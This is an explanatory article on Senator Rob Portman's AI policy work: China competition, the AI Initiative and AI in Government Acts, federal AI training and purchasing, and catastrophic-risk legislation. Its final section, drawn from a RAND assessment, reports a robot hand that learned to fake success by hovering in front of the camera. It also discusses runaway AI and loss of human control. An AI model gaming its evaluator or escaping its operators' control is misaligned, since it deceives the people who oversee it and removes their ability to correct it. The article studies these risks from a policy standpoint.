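# Rob Portman on AI Policy: Competition with China, Federal Use of AI, and Risk

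## Competing with China: the AI Caucus and the first laws, 2018–2021

Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, served in the US Senate from January 2011 to January 2023. After twelve years in the House of Representatives, he joined George W. Bush's cabinet in 2005 as US Trade Representative, negotiating trade agreements. In 2006 he became director of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management. In the Senate he chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a small panel with subpoena power, from 2015 until early 2021. He then spent two years as the senior Republican on its parent body, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Homeland Security Committee).

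Portman took up artificial intelligence late in his career. In March 2019 he and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, founded the Senate AI Caucus, and over the next four years they and a changing group of colleagues wrote much of the first federal legislation on AI. Those laws supported research and set rules for the government's own use of AI, but barely affected private companies. Portman repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason for the work.

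### The caucus and the defense bill

A caucus is an informal group of legislators that can educate members and their staff and help them find cosponsors from the other party. It lacks a committee's powers to compel witnesses, amend a bill or send one to the floor. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the new caucus would connect Congress with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. Brian Schatz, Cory Gardner, Gary Peters and Joni Ernst joined at the start. Aviation Week's *Two U.S. Senators Create Artificial Intelligence Caucus* dates the launch to March 13, a month after President Trump's executive order on AI. Portman described AI that day as "a mix of promise and pitfall".

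The usual way for a caucus bill to become law was through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. Congress has passed one every year for six decades, so a small measure is far more likely to pass as part of it than alone. On its page *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, the Senate AI Caucus counts 15 of its bills as law since 2019, several of them as sections of defense acts.

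Portman later read this as evidence of how closely AI and national security are intertwined. An unnamed Senate aide, interviewed for Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (2021), said that bundling bills this way was partly a "symptom of gridlock", though many of them did have a security component. Both explanations can be true, but the aide's makes the route these bills took weak evidence about what AI policy is fundamentally about. It also means that senators who wanted an AI bill passed had a practical reason to present it as a defense matter.

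### The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act

Heinrich, Portman and Schatz introduced the caucus's first large proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (S. 1558), on May 21, 2019. Bowles, in *A Critical Look at The US Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, quotes Portman's argument for the bill, that China was "engaging in a full court press to unseat the United States' dominance in AI."

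The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019) authorized $300 million for the Department of Energy and $40 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory, for each fiscal year from 2020 to 2024. The National Science Foundation would support up to five centers for AI research and education at $20 million each per year. With all five centers running, the total would be $440 million a year, or $2.2 billion over five years. Press accounts of this funding disagree. Bowles spread it over ten years, and DatacenterDynamics assigned the National Science Foundation's centers to a different agency.

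The bill would also require the White House science office to set up a National Artificial Intelligence Coordination Office as a single point of contact. An interagency committee would write a five-year strategic plan, and an outside advisory committee, with no more than half its seats for industry, would review progress. The coordination office would have no budget line of its own and would rely on contributions from other agencies.

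No one presented the sum as a match for Chinese spending. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose $2.2 Billion to Advance AI Over the Next Five Years* (2019) quotes Heinrich telling reporters, "We will never compete with China from a federal spending level." He was betting on targeted investment and a research environment where good people would want to work.

Heinrich soon made the first attempt to pass the bill, filing its whole text as an amendment to the fiscal year 2020 NDAA, as his office announced in *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. The bill did not become law until a year later, in altered form, as part of the fiscal year 2021 NDAA. By then the House Science Committee had written its own version, and the enacted text drew heavily on it. The aide told Nextgov that the caucus had worked "hand-in-hand" with that committee for months.

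The figures below compare S. 1558 with the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *National AI Initiative Act* (2021). The totals are sums of the yearly amounts.

| Agency | S. 1558, fiscal years 2020–2024 | Enacted law, fiscal years 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $500 million | $4,796 million |
| Department of Energy | $1,500 million | $1,150 million |
| NIST | $200 million | $391 million |
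| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | none | $10 million |
| Total | $2,200 million | $6,347 million |

The total nearly tripled. The Energy Department's share fell from about two thirds to under a fifth, while the National Science Foundation's rose from under a quarter to about three quarters. The comparison somewhat overstates the final law's increase, because S. 1558 counted only the foundation's new centers and left out its existing AI grants, whereas the enacted figure covers AI research and education across the foundation. Both columns show authorizations, which permit spending up to a set amount. Congress must still appropriate the money in a separate law, and it often appropriates less.

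The law kept the coordination office under a new name, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, and replaced the planned centers with a network of research institutes. It also added a requirement that NIST develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The initiative expires ten years after January 1, 2021, according to the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). The law also included a task force on shared computing for researchers, which was not in S. 1558 and which Portman came to treat as the most important piece.

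### From China's ambitions to American bills

Portman made his case about China piecemeal between 2019 and 2021, mostly in press releases and letters. He set out the whole argument only after leaving office, in the *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023), which he submitted that December to the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings on AI policy. He argued that China intends to be the world's dominant AI power by 2030 and is investing to get there, and that AI innovation is a source of national power, both military and commercial. He concluded that the United States must give its researchers the computing they need, ensure that global technical rules suit its firms and values, and stop rivals from taking the research it pays for.

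The 2030 date comes from a 2017 Chinese government plan whose stated goal was to become the world's primary center of AI innovation. "Dominant AI power" is Portman's interpretation of that goal, though not a far-fetched one. To show the scale of the effort, he said that China had 515 state key laboratories as of 2019 and called them equally critical to its military and commercial ambitions.

The National AI Research Resource Task Force Act proposed a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for academic researchers, who cannot afford the machines that large technology companies own. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018, came up with the idea. Under the 2021 law, twelve experts drawn equally from government, universities and private organizations would work out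 who should run the resource, what it should contain and how to sustain it. The National Science Foundation and the White House later named the members, according to the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computer scientists.

Portman stressed access when he spoke to Nextgov in early 2021, saying the act would "democratize access to supercomputing power", especially for researchers "in the middle of the country", and would make America more competitive. In the same article, the aide spoke more starkly of making sure the country does "not totally get lapped by China" on supercomputing. Unlike the aide's argument, Portman's case for access does not depend on competition with China.

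Congress enacted the 2021 defense act over President Trump's veto, but Portman wrote in 2023 that Trump had signed NAIRR into law. The section he cited created only the task force, whose job included assessing whether NAIRR was advisable. Elsewhere in the same statement, he urged Congress to "finally establish" NAIRR, correctly treating it as not yet created.

**Standards.** International technical standards determine whether equipment from different makers works together, and governments with little expertise of their own often adopt them wholesale. A facial recognition standard written around Chinese products would help sell those products and make their uses look normal. In March 2020, Portman and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, led 15 other senators in a letter about such standards to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. Warner's office published the letter with *Portman, Warner, Bipartisan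 Colleagues Express Concern About China's Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* (2020). The senators wrote that China and companies close to its ruling party were promoting surveillance standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They described how Chinese authorities use facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, for tracking and detention. They also cited a Carnegie Endowment finding that Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance systems to 63 countries.

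The letter is the most specific document Portman signed on China and AI, and it has the clearest mechanism. Its signers requested a diplomatic coalition to keep standards bodies focused on technical matters. The legislation that followed was narrower. In June 2020, Portman and Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Colorado, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Standards and National Security Act. According to *Bennet, Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen Military's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), from Bennet's office, the bill would have required the Defense Department to report to Congress on AI standards in the defense industry and on closer ties between its AI center and the military services. Such a report would do little to affect a standards vote in Geneva. The provision in the 2021 law that requires NIST to take part in developing AI standards comes closer to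 addressing the letter's concern.

By 2023 Portman had added trade rules to his case for competing with China. He praised the digital trade chapter of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement and criticized the Office of the US Trade Representative, which he once led, for withdrawing long-standing American proposals on digital trade from talks at the World Trade Organization. He argued that the withdrawal cedes leadership to China. The administration answered that the proposals could limit Congress's ability to regulate technology companies at home. Portman did not address that objection, which is serious for anyone who also wants Congress to be free to write targeted AI rules.

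The last measure, the Safeguarding American Innovation Act, aimed to protect research and took the longest to prepare. It grew out of an investigation mostly about science in general, in which AI was one of several sensitive fields.

### The talent recruitment investigation

In 2019 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Portman and its senior Democrat, Tom Carper of Delaware, examined how China recruits scientists who work in the United States. China's best-known recruitment program is the Thousand Talents Plan, begun in 2008. Staff looked at how the agencies that award research grants had handled such programs, and drew on information from the FBI. That November, the subcommittee published a bipartisan report and held a hearing, *Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise From China's Talent Recruitment Plans*.

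Portman summarized the findings in a March 2020 op-ed for RealClearPolitics. The plan could pay elite researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars to work in Chinese laboratories. The federal government was spending more than $150 billion a year on research and development grants, yet the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had done little about the problem and did not coordinate how they tracked their awards. Federal rules did not require universities hosting foreign researchers to have policies for protecting sensitive work. In a floor speech archived by Vote Smart as *Cloture Motion*, he said China had "effectively stolen" taxpayer-funded research to help its economy and its military.

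The word "stolen" may not fit everything the subcommittee described. Inside Higher Ed reported at the time that the subcommittee's report covered both legal and "extralegal" methods and stressed the "critical importance" of foreign students and international collaboration. It was usually lawful to take a Chinese salary, but not to hide it from an American grant agency. Portman's leading example was Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department. Prosecutors accused Lieber of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan but did not charge him with stealing research. A jury convicted him in 2021 of false statements and tax offenses.

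Portman also quoted an FBI figure that China planned to spend more than $2 trillion between 2008 and 2020. That sum covers improving the country's workforce in general, so it is very little guide to the size of foreign recruitment. The stated length of the inquiry also varies, from eight months in the op-ed and the floor speech to a year in a 2021 press release and two years in the 2023 statement. None of this overturns the central finding that American agencies were giving out very large sums without knowing who else was paying the recipients.

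The bill that Portman and Carper introduced in 2020 addressed that gap and went further. Researchers who hid foreign support on a federal grant application would face criminal penalties. Universities would have to report foreign gifts of $50,000 or more, down from $250,000. The State Department could refuse visas to people seeking to acquire sensitive technology, a power that Portman said both the Trump and Biden administrations had requested. In June 2021 the Senate passed the bill as part of a much larger package on competition with China, as the Homeland Security Committee's Republican staff announced in *Senate Passes Key Portman Priorities in U.S. Innovation and Competition Act*.

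University associations opposed the lower gift threshold because it would greatly increase paperwork without identifying the money that posed a risk. Civil liberties and Asian American groups made a more serious complaint about the government's whole enforcement drive in those years. They argued that it turned failures to disclose into crimes and mainly affected scientists of Chinese descent.

They most often cited the case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. Prosecutors accused him in 2015 of sharing the design of a device called a pocket heater with colleagues in China, but dropped the charges within months. In October 2021 Xi told a House hearing that armed FBI agents had taken him away in handcuffs, according to a news report reposted by China Watch Canada (2021). His arrest came years before Portman's bill and had nothing to do with grant disclosure, but it shows how badly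 investigators can misread ordinary scientific exchange. A bill that widens the grounds for prosecution and visa refusal gives them more chances to make that mistake.

Supporters replied that openness depends on honest disclosure. At the same hearing, Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, made that case for research security generally. Lucas (2021), in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Frank Lucas*, called foreign contributions critical to American competitiveness and argued that protecting research integrity was the way to keep them.

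The hearing showed that six of eight universities that congressional auditors interviewed did not understand the Chinese talent programs or know how to identify them. This supports the argument for clear federal rules, but also the argument against assuming that a professor who left a program off a form meant to deceive.

### Testing the argument against the record

The 515 state key laboratories work across the sciences, from geology to medicine, so the number is not a count of AI laboratories. It also measures how research is organized, which is an input and does not determine the quality of the results. Portman offered no American figure for comparison. The number was four years old when he used it in December 2023, and published models and the chips available to train them would have given senators a much better measure of capability. His allies had already rejected this style of argument.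 Heinrich denied that government money would decide the contest, and in the 2020 letter Portman and his colleagues disputed that China's lax privacy rules gave it an inherent advantage.

His 2023 statement also discusses computing, standards, trade and visas, but conspicuously omits chip controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models, probably the most direct step Washington had taken to preserve its lead. Portman's program aimed to make America stronger and harder to copy from, and the statement takes no position on whether to slow China down by denying it hardware.

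NAIRR is still unfinished. The task force delivered its plan in January 2023 and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later, but a permanent program needs its own law. The CREATE AI Act, which Heinrich and three colleagues had introduced by the time Portman endorsed it in 2023, would establish that program. The bill was still pending in May 2026, three years after Portman left office, when Jon Husted, who now holds one of Ohio's Senate seats, signed on. *Husted joins bill to advance AI for Americans* (2026), from Husted's office, quotes the Republican sponsor, Todd Young, still making the argument about competition with China, warning that the country "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China."

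Congress has acted on research security, though not through Portman's Safeguarding American Innovation Act, which he wrote in 2023 had "yet to become law". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 includes a related rule that bars participants in malign foreign talent programs from federal research awards. Lawmakers still consider the issue unresolved. Babin (2025), in *Opening Statement*, told a House Science hearing in December 2025 that the security of federally funded research was a "growing concern". In July 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, appeared at a Washington think tank's event on the subject, recorded in FDD's *Countering the CCP's Exploitation of US Academic Research* (2026).

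The United States has kept its lead. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from American companies, while the best openly downloadable ones are Chinese and some months behind. Portman called completing NAIRR "one of the single best things Congress could do" for competitiveness, but the country has stayed ahead without a permanent one, mostly because of private companies' computing power. That raises doubts about his proposals, though the benefits of training more researchers at more universities may take longer than five years to show. His worry about 2030 is still reasonable, since the lead is a matter of months and China's target date is four years away. But there is little reason to credit the 2021 laws with keeping the United States ahead.

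## Preparing federal agencies and workers to use AI, 2018–2022

Besides the research laws, which dealt with federal funding, Portman's early AI bills dealt with the government as a buyer of AI. Agencies would keep buying AI whether or not their staff understood it, so he wanted each agency to have people who could judge which systems were good. He said this most clearly in 2022, in the Homeland Security Committee's *Peters and Portman Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding*, where he argued that the government should be sure any AI it buys "actually works" and is ethical and safe enough to use. A year earlier, in the committee's *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding*, he had argued that buyers should also learn how to fix an AI system's problems.

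Both texts are press releases, and neither gives an example of a bad purchase. Later figures support his focus on purchasing. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI applications whose origins agencies disclosed. If most working systems come from vendors, the purchasing office is a sensible place to screen out poor ones.

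### The AI in Government Act

A first version of this bill expired in 2018. Schatz reintroduced it in May 2019 with Portman, Gardner and Kamala Harris, then a senator from California. That November, the Homeland Security Committee adopted a rewrite by Portman and Peters. The committee's report, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), justified the bill partly by citing an estimate that automating routine tasks could save the government up to $41.1 billion a year. It also noted worries about bias, unexplained decisions and a shortage of experts. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost about $2 million a year, roughly half of it for running a website.

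The bill assigned most of its work to three central offices:

- The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, would run an AI Center of Excellence to advise agencies and publish information about their AI projects.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which Portman had once led, would send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI. It had to cover obstacles to adoption and ways to find and reduce discriminatory effects. Each agency would then publish a plan for following the memorandum, or state in writing that it did not use AI and did not expect to.
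- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, would identify the skills that AI work requires, forecast hiring needs, and create or update an occupational series. A series is the official category for a type of federal job, which agencies use when they set qualifications and recruit.

The House passed its version in September 2020, but the bill died on the Senate calendar, according to LegiScan's *US HB2575*. Congress instead put the text into the year-end spending law, and the *AI in Government Act of 2020* took effect on December 27. The final version was slightly weaker than the committee's. The center's legal mandate would last five years instead of ten, GSA no longer had to brief Congress on it every year, and the list of interests that the memorandum had to protect omitted privacy.

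When the House passed the bill, Portman called it "the most significant AI policy change ever passed by Congress," in a release archived by Vote Smart as *House Passes Gardner, Schatz, Portman, Harris Bipartisan Legislation*. That was a generous description of a $2 million program, and within four months Congress had enacted the far larger AI research law. GSA had opened the center in October 2019, over a year before it was required to. Portman's side credited the bill with inspiring that step, both in the committee's report and in another release on Vote Smart. The center's mandate expired in December 2025, though GSA still runs a network on AI for agency staff.

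### The AI Training Act

Peters and Portman introduced the AI Training Act in 2021, following a recommendation from the NSCAI. Congress passed it separately from any defense or spending bill, and President Biden signed it on October 17, 2022.

The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022) requires OMB to provide AI training at least once a year. It covers employees who manage programs, develop or test systems, or work in contracting, logistics or cost estimating, and agency heads can add others. The training must explain how AI works, how it can benefit the government, what risks it carries (including discrimination and threats to privacy), how to reduce those risks, and where the technology is going. OMB must update the training at least every two years and have a way to measure participation. The requirement ends in October 2032.

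The act has two large gaps. It requires OMB to offer training but does not require anyone to take it, and it leaves out the Defense Department. The department was still working on the problem in December 2026, when an official said it was creating some "very basic" but required AI training (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*).

### Following one purchase

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). One was a system that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to analyze aerial images for building damage after disasters. FEMA bought it before OMB issued its current purchasing rules in April 2025, so the case shows what a buyer can miss without those rules.

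Under the current rules, an official planning this purchase should first assemble a team that includes people who know contracting, cybersecurity, privacy and law. The team researches the market and decides whether the system is likely to be "high-impact," meaning its output would be a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. A system whose damage estimates determined who received aid would probably qualify. Bidders on a high-impact system need to know from the start what documentation the agency will require.

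The contract then has to specify who owns the data and who may use the results. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights, and its staff later found they could not share the model's output with state and federal partners, who need it for disaster recovery.

OMB also encourages agencies to test a system before signing a contract. When an agency runs its own evaluation, the test data should be hidden from the vendor and as close as possible to the data the system will process in use. FEMA staff learned that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. Someone who had taken a basic course on how AI works would have had reason to ask about both problems before the contract was awarded.

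After the award, an official must authorize the system to operate and staff must monitor its performance. FEMA's staff told the vendor about the accuracy problems but did not document those conversations. The agency renewed the contract for a year and had retired the system by February 2026.

The duties described here all fall on federal agencies. The AI in Government Act and the AI Training Act do not require developers to test their models, describe their training data or report failures, and the committee's report on the AI in Government Act stated that the bill contained no private-sector mandates. A vendor's obligations to the government depend on its contract. When FEMA bought another tool, this one for drafting disaster plans, staff used an existing contract to save time and found that they could not make the vendor test the tool after the award.

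Standard contract terms would help with that problem, and officials told GAO that they wanted them. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that GSA issued an AI clause around the start of October 2026, which relieved some people who had commented on earlier drafts but also raised worries about how it would work in practice. Even a strong clause would bind only companies that do business with the government. Other senators proposed bills that would bind developers directly.

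### Military measures and contractors' data

Portman and Heinrich had more success with the military's workforce, again through the NDAA. The fiscal year 2020 law included the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act, which dealt with recruiting and keeping digital engineers. The fiscal year 2021 law included parts of their AI for the Armed Forces Act, including AI training for the Defense Department's human resources staff, who have to recognize qualified applicants.

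Their more modest 2019 amendment would have required the Defense Department to brief Congress on how much it used explainable AI, meaning systems whose reasoning a human user can follow, and on the obstacles to using it. It would not have required any weapon or vehicle to be explainable. *Portman Talks About Artificial Intelligence Usage*, in the Scioto Post, an Ohio news site, quotes Portman's case for the amendment: "we also should understand why those systems make the decisions they do." The Senate included the amendment in its version of the fiscal year 2020 NDAA. Heinrich's office later left it off a list of measures the two senators had passed through the defense acts, which suggests, but does not prove, that it was dropped from the final law.

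That list appears in *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, in which Heinrich's office announced two more proposals in 2021. The AI Capabilities and Transparency Act would have created chief digital recruiting officers in defense, energy and intelligence, and a $50 million Pentagon fund for AI prototypes. It would also have directed NIST to set up a way of certifying organizations to review AI systems used by the military, the Energy Department, intelligence agencies and the FBI for effects on Americans' privacy and civil rights. This provision came closer to independent inspection than any of Portman's other proposals on federal use.

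The companion AI for the Military Act would have expanded AI education for junior officers and department leaders. Congress passed neither bill as a separate law, though the fiscal year 2022 NDAA established courses on emerging technology for senior military and civilian leaders.

The Government Ownership and Oversight of Data in Artificial Intelligence (GOOD AI) Act, also from 2021, covered data that contractors collect for an agency, such as facial recognition scans. Companies working for federal law enforcement had misused such data, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *Portman, Peters Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Privacy*. The bill would have required OMB and a working group to ensure that contracts gave the government ultimate ownership of the data and barred contractors from selling or publishing it.

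The GOOD AI Act did not pass under its own name, but in December 2022 Congress gave OMB a very similar duty in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the fiscal year 2023 NDAA. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), OMB needed a way to ensure by December 2024 that AI contracts protected privacy and settled the ownership and security of government data, and it must keep that method up to date.

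### Missed deadlines and rapid growth

Agencies carried out these laws slowly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that GSA had established the center as required, but that OMB and OPM had not finished their required work. The deadlines below are calculated from the dates of enactment.

| Duty | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum on buying and using AI | September 2021 | Issued March 2024 |
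| Agency plans for following it | 180 days after the memorandum | Delayed with the memorandum |
| OPM's new or updated job series | June 2022 | Still missing in May 2024 |
| First AI training | October 2023 | Held in 2023 |

The memorandum was two and a half years late, and agencies could not write their plans for following it until it was issued. The act had no penalty for lateness. In April 2025, OMB replaced the memorandum with two others, one on using AI and one on buying it. According to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*, auditors concluded in March 2026 that OMB's guidance still did not fully address the major privacy risks.

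OPM's failure was due partly to a disagreement over how to classify AI work. It told GAO that a single AI series was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions," Nextgov/FCW reported in *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). OPM planned instead to write a guide to classifying AI work in many kinds of jobs, which it said would satisfy the law. OPM had a point, since a lawyer and a statistician can both work on AI. But the act also allowed it to update an existing series, and GAO kept its recommendation open. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations in GAO's 2023 audit.

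Even so, federal use of AI grew quickly. Brookings counted 710 reported uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. These counts are imprecise. GAO had already counted about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, of which only about 200 were in operation. It also found errors or gaps in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. Clearer reporting instructions explain some of the later increase.

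The growth supports Portman's premise that agencies would adopt AI anyway, but it is weak evidence that his remedies worked, because it coincided with a boom in commercial AI and pressure from three successive administrations. Safeguards have not kept up. More than 85% of the high-impact systems that agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks.

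### Training and its effect on purchases

More than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organizations registered for the 2024 training series, according to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024). Partway through registration, GSA had reported over 12,000, up 41% from the year before, which implies about 8,500 in 2023. George Washington University's law school taught a track on purchasing, Princeton taught one on leadership and policy, and Stanford taught a technical one. Participants gave the series an average satisfaction rating of 92%.

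Registrations do not show who finished the training, how many were buyers, or what anyone learned. One participant in the purchasing track thought such training should be mandatory for all contracting officers. Brookings found that employees still had little incentive to attend, given the other demands on their time.

Legislators have tried to extend AI training to more federal employees. In 2023 Peters and Mike Braun, a Republican from Indiana, proposed the AI Leadership Training Act for federal managers and supervisors, which did not become law. The AI Training Extension Act of 2025, from Representatives Nancy Mace and Shontel Brown, would add supervisors, managers and staff in data and technology jobs, according to *Congresswoman Shontel Brown Leads Bipartisan Push to Equip Federal Workforce* (2025), from Brown's office. That bill was still in a House committee in September 2026, according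 to PolicySoup's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*. Neither bill would fix the shortage that buyers complain about most.

That shortage is of specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's 2026 audit said they had too little access to such people and had worked out on their own how to buy AI. Staff on a Department of Veterans Affairs project to help process benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor. A short course can teach a contracting officer what to ask, but judging the answers often takes an engineer. OPM's unfinished work on AI jobs may therefore have hurt agencies more than any weakness in the training.

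There is no good evidence that the training has changed what agencies buy. GAO found officials turning down or dropping poor deals, but its examples don't show an effect of the training. The Army, which the Training Act does not cover, rejected a proposal to license targeting software at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, because it improved too little on existing tools to justify the price. It made that decision in January 2023, nine months before the first training was due. A better test would compare purchases by offices with many trained staff and offices with few. OMB already has to measure who takes part in the training, so some of the data should exist.

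## AI safety, catastrophic risk and the limits of regulation, 2021–2023

In 2021, Portman and Heinrich asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to make AI safety a separate research subject. NSF had begun funding national AI research institutes the year before, and the senators wanted new ones for safety and for ethics. Heinrich's office published their letter to NSF's director in *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics*.

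The letter defines AI safety as technical work that makes AI systems less dangerous, and AI ethics as quantitative analysis of AI systems to address matters such as fairness and discrimination. The definition of AI ethics is narrow because it leaves out questions that measurement cannot settle, such as whether the police should use facial recognition at all.

The senators argued that the country would benefit from AI at scale only if people trusted it enough to use it. They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Researchers call the difficulty of achieving this the alignment problem. NSF already included safety and ethics across its research themes, but the senators feared that both would remain "merely best practices for different use cases."

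NSF did part of what the senators wanted. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, its call for proposals, built on the first 18 institutes, and the foundation then announced seven more under six themes. One theme was Trustworthy AI, and its institute, TRAILS, is led by the University of Maryland and funded jointly with NIST. NSF says TRAILS involves marginalized communities in the design of AI and studies whether current technical solutions deserve trust. That work is closer to the senators' idea of ethics than to technical safety, and neither ethics nor safety got its own theme. The letter may not have caused even this, because Congress had already stressed "trustworthy" AI in the explanatory statement for the 2021 defense act, which the senators quoted.

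### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Portman introduced his main legislation on catastrophic risks, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, with Peters in June 2022. The Homeland Security Committee approved a revised version in August. Congress then included a further revision in the fiscal year 2023 NDAA, which became law on December 23, less than two weeks before Portman left the Senate.

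The enacted law, in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale." Its examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies."

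AI falls under the last of these, though the definition doesn't mention it. The wording is broad enough to include accidents as well as attacks, and dangers that arise while a technology is still being developed. The bill's supporters usually described the problem more narrowly. Both the committee's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), and Peters's press release, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, warned of AI "being abused."

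Portman's own warning is harder to interpret. In the Homeland Security Committee's release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, he listed "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence" beside new strains of disease, and said some of these risks "may be catastrophic to our country." A runaway use could mean widespread misuse of AI or a system escaping its operators' control. The release also mentions "AI systems gone awry," which fits the second reading better. The committee had cited a more direct 2021 forecast by the National Intelligence Council, an advisory body to US intelligence leaders. As quoted by Breaking Defense, the forecast named "runaway AI" as an existential risk.

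The law requires an assessment of these risks and a plan for responding to catastrophes. The first assessment was due within a year, and a new one is due every ten years after that. Each must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall.

The response plan is an annex to existing federal emergency plans. It must explain how the government would provide for people's basic needs if a disaster knocked out infrastructure and left state and local governments barely working while the military was busy elsewhere. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and Congress must receive a report on the exercise within another year.

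The defense act included the bill without several of its requirements. The table compares the committee's version, in the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), with the law.

| Provision | Committee's bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The president, supported by a new interagency committee | The secretary of homeland security and the FEMA administrator |
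| Review of plans to keep the government running | Due 180 days after the assessment | None |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Part of the assessment | None |
| Forecast of changes in risk | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Publication | Unclassified assessment and public strategy, with classified annexes allowed | No requirement |

Portman had emphasized two features in his press release, the interagency committee and the review of continuity plans. An earlier change probably weakened the bill as much. The bill as introduced gave the president one year to write the response strategy, but the revised version that Portman offered in committee with Alex Padilla of California turned the strategy into an annex with no deadline, and the final law kept that change. The law also gave the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the required assessments and reports, according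 to the U.S. Code.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, supported the bill on grounds of cost. Its paper *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* compared the more than $16 trillion that COVID-19 had cost the country with a White House estimate that $65 billion would help prevent the next pandemic. That is a good argument for pandemic preparation, where officials know roughly what to buy, but nobody had a comparable list of purchases for AI.

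### What the first assessment concluded about AI

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research center that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, runs for the department. RAND announced the assessment in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on October 31, 2024, ten months after the law's deadline.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) treated AI differently from the other five threats it studied because AI makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire," whereas an asteroid does damage directly. Malicious people can use AI to cause a catastrophe, or a system can fail by pursuing something other than what its makers intended. The report illustrated the second problem with a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it when a human observer thought it had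 succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grabbing it.

They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain," meaning that analysts cannot agree on how to model it, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. They expected the risk to grow over the next decade but could not say by how much. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years.

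That last finding deserves less weight than the rest. The two works cited for it concern AI consciousness and whether language models gain abilities suddenly, and neither settles whether people could lose control of a capable system. The assessment also discussed GPT-4-generation models, which are far weaker than those of 2026. And if there is too little evidence to support a forecast, that lack of evidence isn't much reassurance. In a 2022 survey reported in the same chapter, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad.

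Later work has given the subject more attention. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), another RAND study, lists loss of human control among AI's potential catastrophic harms, alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons.

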